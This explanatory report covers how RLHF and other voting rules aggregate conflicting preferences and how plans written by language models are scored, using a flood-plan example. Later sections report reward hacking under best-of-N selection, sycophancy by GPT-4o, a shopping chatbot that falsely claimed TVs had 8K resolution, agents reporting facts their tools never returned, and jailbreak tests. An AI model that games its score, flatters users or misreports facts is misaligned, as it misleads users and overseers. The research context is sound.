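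These are worst cases, and a typical city may lose much less. But the results for RLHF are worse when the trained model has to stay close to the original one, as it usually does. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β, and may have no limit, depending on how the developer samples pairs. The fit may be accurate for the answers raters compared most often but wrong for those the model is allowed to choose between.

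### Rules for a shared decision

The city can replace the pooled fit with another rule, but each alternative has its own drawback. The table shows the main alternatives applied to the first two examples, assuming reliable choices.

| Rule | Two plans (60% by 1, 40% by 5) | Three plans | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fit (Borda count) | A | B | Strength of preference, and independence from the other plans on the list |
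| Highest average utility | B | Depends on the strengths | Any protection for a group that loses badly |
| Best result for the worst-off group | Depends on each group's zero point | Depends on utilities | Gains to everyone else, however large |
| Maximal lottery | A | A | Strength of preference, and sometimes a definite answer |
| One reward model per group | A for some, B for others | A for some, B for others | A single decision |
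| Report the conflict | No choice | No choice | The decision itself |

Choosing the plan with the highest average utility requires knowing how strongly people prefer one plan to another. Response times can reveal this under certain conditions, and so can asking people about lotteries between plans. Asking each person more than one question also helps, because with only one answer each, a group of indifferent people can look the same as a group split between two opposed camps. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole mix of preferences under mild conditions, at least when rewards are linear.

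But the city still has to decide how one person's unit of utility compares with another's, and no amount of choice data can settle that. If it measures utility by what people would pay, residents with more money count for more. Giving everyone the same 100 points to distribute avoids this, but then a family whose home will flood has no more influence than someone who lives on a hill.

When people's goals conflict, a designer may prefer to protect the worst-off group. The best-known proposal of this kind in RLHF is MaxMin-RLHF (2024). Chakraborty and colleagues argue in it that standard RLHF can follow the majority and ignore a minority. Their method estimates a separate reward function for each group and trains the model to maximize the lowest expected reward among the groups.

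This rule needs even more information than an average, because it compares levels of utility as well as differences. In the two-plan example, suppose the majority values A at 6 and B at 5, and the minority values A at 0 and B at 5. The worst-off group gets 0 under A and 5 under B, so the city picks B. Now suppose the majority values A at 1 and B at 0, and the minority values A at 10 and B at 15. The gaps are still 1 and 5, and everyone makes the same choices, but the worst-off group gets 1 under A and 0 under B, so the city picks A. Comparisons don't fix a zero point, so every group would also have to rate the same barely acceptable outcome.

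The rule also ignores how many people are in each group. A small benefit to a group of 50 can outweigh a large benefit to a group of 50,000, which gives people a reason to argue over how the city defines the groups.

The maximal lotteries rule avoids comparing one person's utility with another's. It chooses a lottery (a probability for each option) that no other lottery would beat by majority preference on average. If one option beats all the others, it gets 100%. In the three-plan example that option is A, whether or not C is on the list. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 70 to 30, every plan gets a third. Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model directly towards such a lottery. Gölz and colleagues prove that it achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee, even when the model has to stay close to the original.

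That guarantee covers worst cases, so the rule isn't necessarily best in every case. With reliable raters, a maximal lottery always picks A in the two-plan example, even though B has the higher average. Randomness is also easier to accept in a chatbot, which answers many people and can vary its replies, than in a city that builds one flood wall. Residents would probably object to a random draw, though a lottery that gives each plan a one-third chance would at least show officials that the preferences form a cycle.

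### One reward model per group or person

The city could instead fit one reward function to the homeowners' answers and another to the tenants'. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that group people by demographics or by patterns in their answers. Other methods give each person their own mix of a few shared reward functions, so a handful of answers is enough to estimate a new person's mix.

Separate models are a natural solution when a system can give different people different things. If half of a chatbot's users value only answer 1 and the other half value only answer 2, a policy that treats all users the same can give them at most half of what they want on average, but a policy that takes the user's group as input can give everyone the answer they value.

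Groups often overlap, though. A tenant may also be over 70 and live near the river. Ten such yes-or-no categories produce up to 1,024 combinations, most with very few people. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy that serves all the groups. The method keeps a lottery for each group, combines the lotteries of the current user's groups, and updates them from that user's single comparison. With enough data, it achieves the best possible distortion guarantee in every group. If nearly all of a group's members share a favorite that the policy is allowed to choose, the group's distortion approaches 1.

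Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. For the worst-served group, average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning on the whole population. This means the best single lottery for that group would have been 8% better than what the method gave it, and 28% better than what Nash learning gave it. Choosing a coffee is much easier than choosing a flood plan, because there are few options and one person's coffee doesn't affect anyone else's.

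Small groups remain hard to learn about. The error bound depends on how many people from the group have answered, so learning about a group that makes up 5% of the population takes about 20 times as many total answers as learning the population average. Asking about pairs that include an option the current policy is likely to choose reduces this number. With 10 options, the bound requires a fifth as many answers as with random pairs.

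Separate reward models for each group must still be combined when the groups share a decision. The city can send different evacuation advice to tenants and homeowners, but it must choose one wall for both. The two models' scales may not match when it combines them. If the tenants answer in a hurry, the reward differences fitted to their answers shrink, so a simple average of the two models would give their preferences less weight, as if they cared less.

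Halpern and colleagues also note that personalizing to each user can narrow the information people see and reinforce the views they already hold. A resident who dislikes evacuating might get advice that understates the need to. The city would be wise to personalize how it explains a warning but not whether it gives one.

### Reporting the conflict

Instead of resolving the conflict, a reward model can show where it is. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the model predicts a range of scores for each option. In the simplest version, each option has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

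$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The standard deviation represents differences between raters and anything else that affects their answers but isn't in the model's input. More data won't necessarily shrink it.

A 60–40 split on one pair could mean a small difference in means with little spread, or a large difference with a lot of spread, since the probability depends only on the ratio of the difference to the spread. The model therefore has to learn each option's spread from comparisons with many other options. The spread doesn't show who disagrees, so the city still needs to record which groups its raters belong to.

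Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on an Anthropic dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful chatbot answer and others the less harmful one. The models had no information about which instruction each rater had followed. In the simplest version, the predicted means explained 89% of the variation in scores for a model trained only on the helpfulness choices, 77% for one trained only on the harmlessness choices, and 53% for one trained on both. The drop correctly indicated that the combined data reflected two conflicting goals.

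They then scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted range, which penalizes answers that raters might strongly dislike. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of data preferred the harmful answer in 25% of cases. A version that predicts a probability for each of several score levels preferred it in 13% of cases when using the cautious score. On harmless prompts, it picked the more helpful answer 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The experiment tested only the reward models and didn't use them to train a chatbot.

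The city could use the same approach to screen plans. Suppose one plan has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and another has a mean of 2.2 and a standard deviation of 2. Their 1st percentiles are about 1.5 and −2.5, so the cautious score favors the first plan even though the second has a slightly higher mean. Using this score is itself a value judgment. It gives people with strong objections a veto, and it tends to favor whatever the city already does if residents are used to it.

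Reporting each group's scores separately works best when somebody accountable makes the final decision. A city council, for example, could see each plan's score for homeowners and for tenants, along with how many people each score is based on, and then explain its choice in public. A chatbot has to reply within seconds, which leaves no time for a person to review each conflict, so its developer has to choose a rule in advance.

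### Hired raters and people who rate nothing

All of these rules combine the preferences of the people who answer. These people are often hired workers who will never be affected by the result, while the stakeholders may not have rated anything. According to Halpern and colleagues, a preference model has to generalize in several ways, including from a sample of raters to a wider population.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This slightly improves the answers for most users but badly harms the students who need the grant to afford college. These raters at least use the product, whereas a city that hires raters online may get none who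 live near its river.

This doesn't matter if the raters only apply an engineering standard, but they have no special authority to decide how to weigh hospital access against keeping homes dry. A city could hire workers to check whether each plan's claims are clear and consistent, and leave the trade-offs to residents.

When some groups are underrepresented, the city can give their answers more weight. Suppose tenants are 40% of residents but only 10 of the 100 raters, and 70% of the 90 homeowners and 2 of the 10 tenants prefer the flood wall. Support for the wall is 65% before weighting, but weighting each group by its share of residents lowers it to 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%. The tenants' figure comes from only 10 people, though, and the true rate could be from about 6% to 51%. Weighting corrects the balance between groups but adds no information about the small one, so it would be better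 to recruit more tenants. The tenants who answer may also differ from those who don't have time to.

Weighting can't help groups with no raters, such as young children, people who will move to the city later, or a town downstream that gets more water when the city builds a wall, so someone has to speak for them. The city could ask hired workers to predict what tenants would choose and check the predictions against a small sample of real tenants before relying on them, but it can't check predictions about future residents this way.

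For these groups, a written principle may be more reliable than an imagined preference. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle, such as being helpful or avoiding harm, as a voter that compares options. The city could add "don't raise flood levels downstream" as a voter and use a river model to determine how it votes. The city would still have to decide how much weight to give this voter. If the weight is small, enough votes for the wall would override it, so if the city believes it has no right to flood its neighbors, it should exclude plans that would do so before anyone votes.

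## Scoring plans written by a language model

A language model can write hundreds of flood plans in a day, and the city's engineers can't study them all. A score can narrow the list. The city can fit the score to raters' choices, like any other reward function, but it first has to rule out unacceptable plans and decide what raters should compare. The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Reject every plan that breaks a hard constraint, such as a legal limit.
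2. Decide whether to score the plan's text, its predicted outcome or a record of people carrying it out.
3. Ask raters to compare pairs of plans in that form, and repeat some pairs to check consistency.
4. Fit a reward to the comparisons.
5. Test the reward on comparisons that the fit didn't use.
6. Test whether plans with higher scores work better in practice.

*A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues, 2025) defines a plan as a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal state. They point out that tests of planning often check only whether a plan reaches its goal, and neglect its quality and cost. For the city, reaching the goal is a minimum requirement, so the score has to compare plans that all meet it.

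### A worked example

Suppose the model writes three plans to protect the same streets. The city gives each plan one penalty point for every 10 hours of setup, every $10,000 of cost and every 5 percentage points in the chance of serious failure.

| Plan | Setup time | Cost | Chance of serious failure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 hours | $20,000 | 10% | −(2 + 2 + 2) = −6.0 |
| Y | 30 hours | $20,000 | 2% | −(3 + 2 + 0.4) = −5.4 |
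| Z | 10 hours | $5,000 | 4% | −(1 + 0.5 + 0.8) = −2.3 |

Plan Z has the best score, but it closes the only road to the hospital. If that is unacceptable, the city should reject Z before scoring the plans, because subtracting 3 points for the closed road would leave Z at −5.3, still ahead of Y. The city also has to check the road on a map, because the language model can write that the road stays open when the plan closes it.

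In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) include a similar rule in their scoring of AI agents. An agent that makes one or two redundant searches can still get 4 points out of 5. An agent that reports a fact its tools never returned gets 1 point, however well it did everything else.

With Z removed, Y wins. These weights count a 100% chance of failure as 20 points, or $200,000. Officials can debate the dollar figure more easily than "one point per 5 percentage points."

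If hurried raters give risk only a quarter of that weight, X's score becomes −(2 + 2 + 0.5) = −4.5 and Y's becomes −(3 + 2 + 0.1) = −5.1, so the city picks X. It now values a serious failure at $50,000, although nobody decided that it should. With β at 1, careful raters would choose Y over X 65% of the time, and hurried raters only 35%.

The quarter is invented, but any risk weight below 0.625 reverses the choice. If haste shrank all three weights equally, Y would stay ahead. The city can test whether haste shrinks the risk weight more than the time weight by showing raters a pair in which one plan is 10 hours faster and 5 percentage points riskier. Careful raters would split evenly, and hurried raters would pick the faster plan 68% of the time. About 120 answers from each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

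### Scoring the text

The easiest way to score a plan is to have raters read it, since nobody has to build a simulator or run a drill. But raters may not be able to tell from the text which plan will work.

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people prefer the plans that help them more, using 126 participants and 300 math and trivia questions. Language models wrote two step-by-step plans for each question. Participants picked the plan they thought would help them more, then followed one of the two, chosen at random. They had 180 seconds to answer, with either a calculator or a search tool. The study collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to follow a plan. It counted a plan as more helpful if people answered more accurately and quickly with it, after adjusting for each person's skill.

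| What predicts the more helpful plan | Right on math | Right on trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' preferences | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o, asked which plan would help more | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Six reward models | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |
| Results of a GPT-4o agent following each plan | 57.3% | 62.7% |

Guessing would score 50%. These figures probably make the predictors look somewhat worse than they are, because people followed each plan only about seven times on average. If one plan truly works 80% of the time and the other 70%, comparing their accuracy over seven attempts each would identify the better plan only about two-thirds of the time, so even a perfect predictor would seem wrong on about a third of such pairs.

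The random assignment provides stronger evidence. People generally did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had picked, so their preferences didn't predict what would help them personally either.

Participants liked shorter plans and, for trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. Five such surface features explained 12–14% of the variation in people's preferences and 37–58% in the models' preferences, but at most 5% in what helped people. Many problems appeared only when someone followed the plan. For a question about a film director, people preferred the plan to look up the "biggest box office hit" over the plan to look up "major films." Five of them searched for "biggest box office hit" and landed on an irrelevant page.

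Balepur and colleagues had checked all the plans by hand, so the choice was usually between two decent ones. Their attention checks included clearly incorrect plans, and only seven people failed any of them. Raters can probably use the text to reject bad flood plans, then, but the city shouldn't rely on it to choose between good ones.

Experts have similar trouble. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one research idea, which took 103 hours on average. A language model had written 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. Reviewers had already scored the written ideas from 1 to 10, and 58 reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

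| Source of the idea | Expected effectiveness, from the text | Effectiveness after execution |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Human experts | 4.83 | 4.78 |

The model's ideas scored well ahead as written proposals and slightly behind after execution, although 43 projects were too few to make the final difference statistically significant. Scores before and after execution were mostly weakly correlated, partly because reviewers of the text often assumed that the method would work. The ideas came from a 2024 model, and a current one may well write better ideas, but that wouldn't make reviewers better at predicting results.

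But executing ideas is expensive. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour and a $600 bonus, so an average project cost about $2,660, not counting computing and reviews. They suggest training models on past results to predict which ideas will work. A city could do the same with records of past floods, if it has enough of them.

### Scoring the predicted outcome

The city could run both 20-page plans through a river model and show raters the predicted setup time, cost and flooding instead of the plans themselves. Raters then only have to say which outcome they prefer, and good writing doesn't raise a plan's score.

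In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on shopping chatbots. They trained one chatbot on ratings that a simulated customer gave right after the conversation, and another on ratings given after the customer had bought something and found out whether it met their needs. In a later study, 200 real people used the chatbots.

| Result for real users | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
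|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility is −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the customer's requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest product that does. Users were about equally satisfied with both chatbots right after the chat, although one often led people to buy the wrong product. In one example, it falsely told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution.

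Liang and colleagues explain that a chatbot can raise an immediate rating by making the customer too optimistic. It can't do this if a simulator predicts the outcome without using what the chatbot told the customer. Similarly, the city has to score each plan with the river model's own estimate of the chance of failure. If it copies "2% chance of failure" from the plan's text into the score, a language model that learns from the score will learn to write smaller numbers.

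The weakness of this approach is that the simulator can be wrong. Predicting whether a flood barrier will fail, perhaps because a truck gets stuck, is harder than checking whether a television has 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long processes with many stages. In the worked example, the city should prefer X if Y's true chance of failure is above 5%, so an error of just over three percentage points would lead it to choose the wrong plan.

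A simulator can also miss mistakes in carrying out a plan, as a river model would if it assumed that crews follow every instruction correctly. Balepur and colleagues studied 100 failed attempts to follow unhelpful plans and found that most of the failures came from valid steps that a person or an AI agent had carried out badly.

### Scoring an executed run

A drill reveals unclear instructions, missing equipment and steps that take twice as long as planned, but it is poor at revealing rare failures. With the city's weights, a run of X scores −4 if it succeeds and −24 if it fails, and a run of Y scores −5 or −25. If the city runs each plan once, X gets the better score 90% of the time, although Y is better on average. The city would need about 330 runs of each plan to have a 95% chance of ranking them correctly. Drills are therefore best for finding common problems, and simulations for estimating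 small risks.

Wang, Hu and colleagues built Plan-RewardBench to test how well AI systems can judge records of software agents' runs, called trajectories. It contains 1,171 pairs of trajectories. Each trajectory includes the agent's messages, its use of tools and what the tools returned. Both agents in a pair had the same task and tools.

About 70% of the trajectories are ordinary runs by different models. The rest contain deliberate errors, such as ignoring a change to the budget or repeating a failed step. A panel of language models scored each trajectory, and the researchers paired high-scoring trajectories with lower-scoring ones. They then tested reward models, which score each trajectory separately, and language-model judges, which read both trajectories in a pair and pick one.

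| System | Hard planning with several user requests | Recovering from errors | Refusing unsafe requests | Average of all seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus (language-model judge) | 68.8% | 73.8% | 55.9% | 70.0% |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (reward model) | 65.0% | 69.8% | 58.5% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5 (language-model judge) | 45.8% | 69.4% | 84.8% | 68.5% |
| RRM-32B (reward model that compares pairs and explains its choice) | 62.1% | 67.2% | 60.3% | 66.5% |

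No system was best at everything, and the averages hide large differences. GPT-5 was the best at judging refusals but did worse than chance on the hardest planning tasks. Newer models may do better. Accuracy fell sharply on very long inputs, and several systems did worse than chance on inputs over 32,000 tokens. The accuracy of language-model judges fell the most, probably because they had to read two trajectories at once.

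The mistakes followed patterns that a city should watch for. Judges often rewarded agents for using unnecessary tools or retrying a failed step without changing anything. Some preferred an agent that completed the user's original request over one that noticed the user had changed it. If the mayor changes the priorities on the second day of a drill, a judge with this bias might favor the crew that ignored the change.

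The benchmark's labels are also uncertain because they came from language models. Two people independently judged 291 of the pairs and agreed well with each other (kappa between 0.71 and 0.86, depending on the type of task), but this doesn't show how often they agreed with the labels.

### Rubrics for research plans

In fields such as medicine, carrying out thousands of plans to train a model would be slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, therefore score the text of research plans against rubrics:

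1. A language model reads a published paper and writes a research goal and 15 criteria for a good plan. A second model keeps the best 10.
2. The model in training sees only the goal and writes a plan of up to 750 words.
3. A frozen copy of the model grades the plan using the criteria. A criterion counts as met only if that part of the plan also follows seven general guidelines, such as being specific and using resources efficiently.
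4. The reward is the share of criteria met, minus 1 if the plan is too long or in the wrong format.

A plan that meets 7 of 10 criteria scores 0.7, or −0.3 if it is 800 words long. Without the length limit, the model learned to write much longer plans, because longer plans are more likely to touch on every criterion.

Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans from before and after training for 100 research goals.

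| Question to the experts | Chose the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Which is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better meets the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which is clearer to execute? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

The first three answers are encouraging, but nobody carried out the plans. The last two answers are a reason to doubt the prediction of better results, since people often fail by carrying out good steps badly. The grader may have caused part of the problem. As training continued, it gave the plans higher marks for efficient use of resources, while a stronger model gave them lower marks.

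Language-model judges also matched the experts poorly on individual plans, with a kappa of only 0.297 between the majority verdict of three leading models and the experts' consensus. Goel and colleagues argue that such judgments are noisy for single plans but still useful in aggregate. Aggregate scores are good enough for comparing two versions of a model, but a city choosing one plan needs reliable judgments of individual plans.

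Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) also point out in *PaperGym* that a rubric can repeat the question. If the city asks for "a plan with two evacuation routes" and a criterion is "the plan has two evacuation routes," a model can earn the point by repeating the phrase. They asked a language model which criteria it could infer from the question alone, and it identified 31% of those in Goel and colleagues' machine-learning data. Their own method takes the question from a paper's goal and background, and bases the criteria on a reference answer taken from the paper's method and experiments. This reduced the figure to 3.7%.

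It is reasonable for the rubric to repeat some of the request's requirements, because a plan that ignores them is a bad one. The city can check those requirements when it applies its hard constraints, and use the rubric for things the request didn't mention, such as what crews should do if a pump breaks.

PaperGym uses each rubric twice in training. First, a copy of the model that can see the rubric guides the model word by word. Then the rubric provides the reward, with 70% of the weight on criteria for the particular question and 30% on general ones. A plan that meets 60% of the specific criteria and 80% of the general ones gets a reward of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.66. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.7 to 38.6.

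A language-model judge compared plans from three versions of a small model for Goel and colleagues' research goals. It chose the plan from the version trained on PaperGym 58.1% of the time, the one from the version trained on another rubric dataset, RubricHub Science, 28.2% of the time, and the one from the untrained version 13.7% of the time.

These results don't show that less repetition made the difference, because the two datasets differ in other ways too. In a separate test, criteria that a model wrote from the question alone worked better than criteria it wrote when it could also see the paper's answer, and a combination of both worked best. The same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote the criteria, measured the repetition and scored the benchmark answers. As in Goel and colleagues' study, nobody carried out the plans.

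### Votes by simulated stakeholders

A score can also come from a vote. Tanugula, Chintapalli and Chandra (2025), in *Lark*, have a language model write several strategies, improve some of them, and then play the part of each stakeholder and rank them all. If there are *k* strategies and stakeholder *j* has influence $w_j$, strategy *x* gets a weighted Borda count:

$$B(x) = \sum_j w_j\,\big(k - \text{rank}_j(x)\big)$$

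Lark then lowers the scores of strategies whose text exceeds a target length. It copies some of the best strategies and adapts the copies to particular groups. In the tests, this cycle ran five times.

In the earlier voting example with plans A, B and C, suppose the 60% group is homeowners and the 40% group is tenants. B again beats A, by 1.4 to 1.2. But if B's text is 50% over the target length and the penalty rate is 0.5, B loses a quarter of its score and drops to 1.05. A now wins because B's text is too long, which has nothing to do with what homeowners or tenants want. A city that wants short plans should shorten them before the vote.

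Tanugula and colleagues tested Lark on 30 invented scenarios, including proposing policies and choosing sites for infrastructure. Language-model judges gave it an average of 29.4 points out of 50, compared with 23.7 for the model it was built on. Replacing the ranked vote with simple averaging lowered the score by 2.4 points. OpenAI's o3 scored 28.8 without a vote, which wasn't significantly different from Lark's score.

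The judges scored qualities such as completeness and feasibility. No real stakeholder took part, so the test doesn't show whether the simulated votes matched what people want. The city could use simulated stakeholders to find objections early, such as a plan's lack of transport for tenants without cars. It shouldn't count the simulated votes as residents' votes, and someone still has to justify giving homeowners 60% of the influence.

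### Choosing a scoring method

| Method | What it needs | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | Several hundred human comparisons | Weighing time, cost and risk | It reproduces raters' systematic errors |
| Language-model judge | A prompt and some human checks | Screening many plans quickly | It can reward surface features and needless effort |
| Rubric | Experts who can write good criteria | Finding missing parts and explaining a score | A plan can meet every criterion and still be hard to carry out |
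| Simulator | A tested model of the river and the crews | Estimating rare failures | Its errors carry over into every score |

The city can combine these methods because they do different jobs. A program and a map can check the hard constraints. A language-model judge with a rubric can flag plans that leave something out, and a simulator can estimate each remaining plan's setup time, cost and risk. A learned reward then only has to weigh those three numbers, which takes much less data than learning to score whole texts. If paired plans typically differ by about one point on each factor, and the three factors vary independently, 300 answers would be enough to estimate each weight to within about 0.3 points. Engineers can then read the few best-scoring plans and run drills to check that crews can follow them.

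This arrangement reserves people's judgment for deciding how much delay or expense is worth accepting to avoid a failure, which only people can settle. It works less well for qualities that are hard to put into numbers, such as whether residents will trust the plan. For those, raters would still have to compare the plans directly.

### Testing the score

The test comparisons should include plans and raters that were not in the fitting data. Otherwise, the reward model may do well only because the fitting data included the same plan in another pair. The city also needs a realistic accuracy target, because careful raters choose Y over X only 65% of the time, so even the correct reward can't predict more than 65% of their answers to that pair.

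Held-out comparisons can't reveal an error that all the raters share. Suppose hurried raters give risk a quarter of its proper weight, and they supply both the training and the test answers. A reward function that learns the same weight would predict the test answers as well as any could, but would still give the wrong plan the highest score. Some of the test answers should therefore come from raters with no time limit.

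The city should test the simulator's predictions separately from the weights. Among plans with a predicted 2% chance of failure, about one in 50 should fail. To be 95% confident that a plan's true risk is below 5%, the city would need 59 runs in a row without a failure. It will therefore have to rely mostly on records from other cities and on tests of individual parts, such as pumps.

The city could test the ranking with random assignment, as Balepur and colleagues did in their study. For each pair of plans, it would choose at random which one a crew follows in an exercise, then check whether crews do better with the higher-scoring plans. Detecting an increase in the success rate from 60% to 70% would take about 360 exercises with each kind of plan. That is too many for full drills but may be possible with short tabletop exercises shared among several cities.

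Wang, Hu and colleagues ran a test of this kind on software agents, whose attempts are easy to repeat. An agent made four attempts at each task in a separate benchmark, a judge picked one, and the benchmark's own program scored it. Random picks scored 49.3 and Qwen-Plus's picks scored 55.1, while always picking the best attempt would have scored 61.5. Qwen-Plus therefore achieved about half of the possible improvement, although it was right on only 70% of the pairs in Plan-RewardBench. With hundreds of candidates instead of four, the plan that the judge scores highest is more likely to be one it has overrated.

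## Choosing a plan when the score may be wrong

Best-of-N selection means generating N plans and keeping the one with the highest score. Raising N takes the city little effort, because a language model writes the plans and a program scores them. But a plan can rank first because it is good or because its score is too high, and a larger N makes both kinds of plan more likely to appear.

### Why the top plan is usually overrated

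Suppose a plan's score is its true quality plus an independent random error, and both are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 16 normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for how much of that is real:

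$$\text{expected quality} = \text{score} \times \frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of error}}$$

The fraction here is one half, so the winning plan is truly about 1.25 better than average.

| Plans generated | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | True quality of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
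| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

More candidates still help in this example, although the true benefit is smaller than the increase in score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this gap to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value.

Discounting every score by half doesn't change which plan ranks first, but discounting less reliable scores more heavily can. A plan with a score of 2.5 and an error of 1 has an expected quality of 1.25, while a plan with a score of 2.2 and an error of 0.5 has an expected quality of 1.76, so the city should choose the second.

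### When all raters make the same mistake

Averaging nine independent raters would cut the random error to a third, and the best of 16 plans would then be 1.68 better than average. If the error comes from every rater overvaluing confident wording, averaging does not reduce it, and the figure stays at 1.25.

The damage is greater when plans differ more in wording than in quality, as they may if one language model wrote them all. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of only 0.2, while confident wording moves scores by a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 plans is then expected to be 1.73 units more confidently worded than the average plan, but only 0.07 units better. With 1,000 plans, the figures are 3.18 and 0.13, so adding candidates mostly selects for more confident wording. If confidently worded plans also leave out warnings, and each unit of confidence lowers true quality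 by 0.3 without raters noticing, the highest-scoring plan is expected to be 0.45 units worse than average with 16 candidates and 0.83 units worse with 1,000.

Real reward models have weaknesses like this. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured how surface features of answers, such as length and lists, relate to preferences. On average, these features had a correlation of +0.36 with the choices of trained models and −0.12 with people's choices, so the models had learned to reward features that people slightly disliked. Other biases come from the raters. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that people systematically reward answers that agree with them, and that the preferred answers in preference datasets tend to be longer.

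*Reward Bias Substitution* mainly argues that when only one bias is corrected, choosing the highest-scoring plan still favors plans that benefit from the others. Suppose quality, confidence and length contribute equally and independently to the score. The highest-scoring of 16 plans is then, on average, 1.02 standard deviations above the mean on each. Removing length from the score raises the chosen plan's quality to 1.25, but raises its excess confidence by the same amount. Some biases are also hard to remove. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models can favor the writing style of particular language models, and argues that no simple global correction works because style and content are entangled.

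### How over-optimization became measurable

Reward over-optimization happens when pushing a score higher makes the true result worse. Gao and colleagues measured it by using a large reward model instead of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimized answers against the small models. The large model's score for these answers rose and then fell. Normally distributed random error can't cause such a fall, so they attribute it mainly to answers unlike any in the training data. For example, a reward model trained only on cases where longer answers are better will keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

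For best-of-N selection, they found that the true gain follows

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}}$$

Here *d* measures how far selection moves the answers from what the language model would normally write, α is the initial benefit and β is the damage from going too far. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain is 0.90 at N = 16, peaks at 1.00 near N = 150 and falls to 0.66 at N = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted their results up to N = 60,000.

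### What recent tests of best-of-N selection found

A reward model's average accuracy can hide errors among its highest scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that with 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of answers by score about half the time. They prove that adding candidates keeps helping if errors are independent of quality and normally distributed, but that if very large errors are common enough, the winner's quality eventually falls back to that of a plan picked at random.

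Picking the plan with the highest score can do worse than picking at random if the score is least reliable for bad plans. Suppose half the plans are sound, with a true quality of 1, and the rest are useless, with a true quality of 0. The scoring errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for sound plans and 2 for useless ones. The score ranks a sound plan above a useless one 69% of the time. But the highest-scoring of 16 plans is sound only about 20% of the time, compared with 50% for a random pick, because useless plans produce most of the highest scores.

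Gui and colleagues then looked for such failures in real data, with 13 reward models, five tasks and 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, the highest-scoring eighth of the answers was worse than average, and all six involved writing code. One model was most accurate with two candidates and 5.9 percentage points less accurate with 32. For three others, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs was 7.6 to 17.1 points worse than picking one at random. Serious failures were uncommon, but a city couldn't assume its own scorer is safe, because none of these tasks closely resembles scoring flood plans.

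The same problem affects robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that increasing N made the selection of robot actions with overly high scores more likely.

### Training against a reward model

Best-of-N selection leaves the language model unchanged, so the city can undo the damage by generating fewer plans, whereas training against the score changes how the model writes every plan. Lambert considers over-optimization unavoidable in RLHF because a learned reward is only an approximation. He lists stock phrases, hedging and flattery among its common signs. In April 2025, for example, a user told OpenAI's GPT-4o that they felt like a god and a prophet, and the model called this "incredibly powerful." Lambert notes that preference data can encourage such replies if it favors supportive replies over accurate ones.

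More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\ K\}}$$

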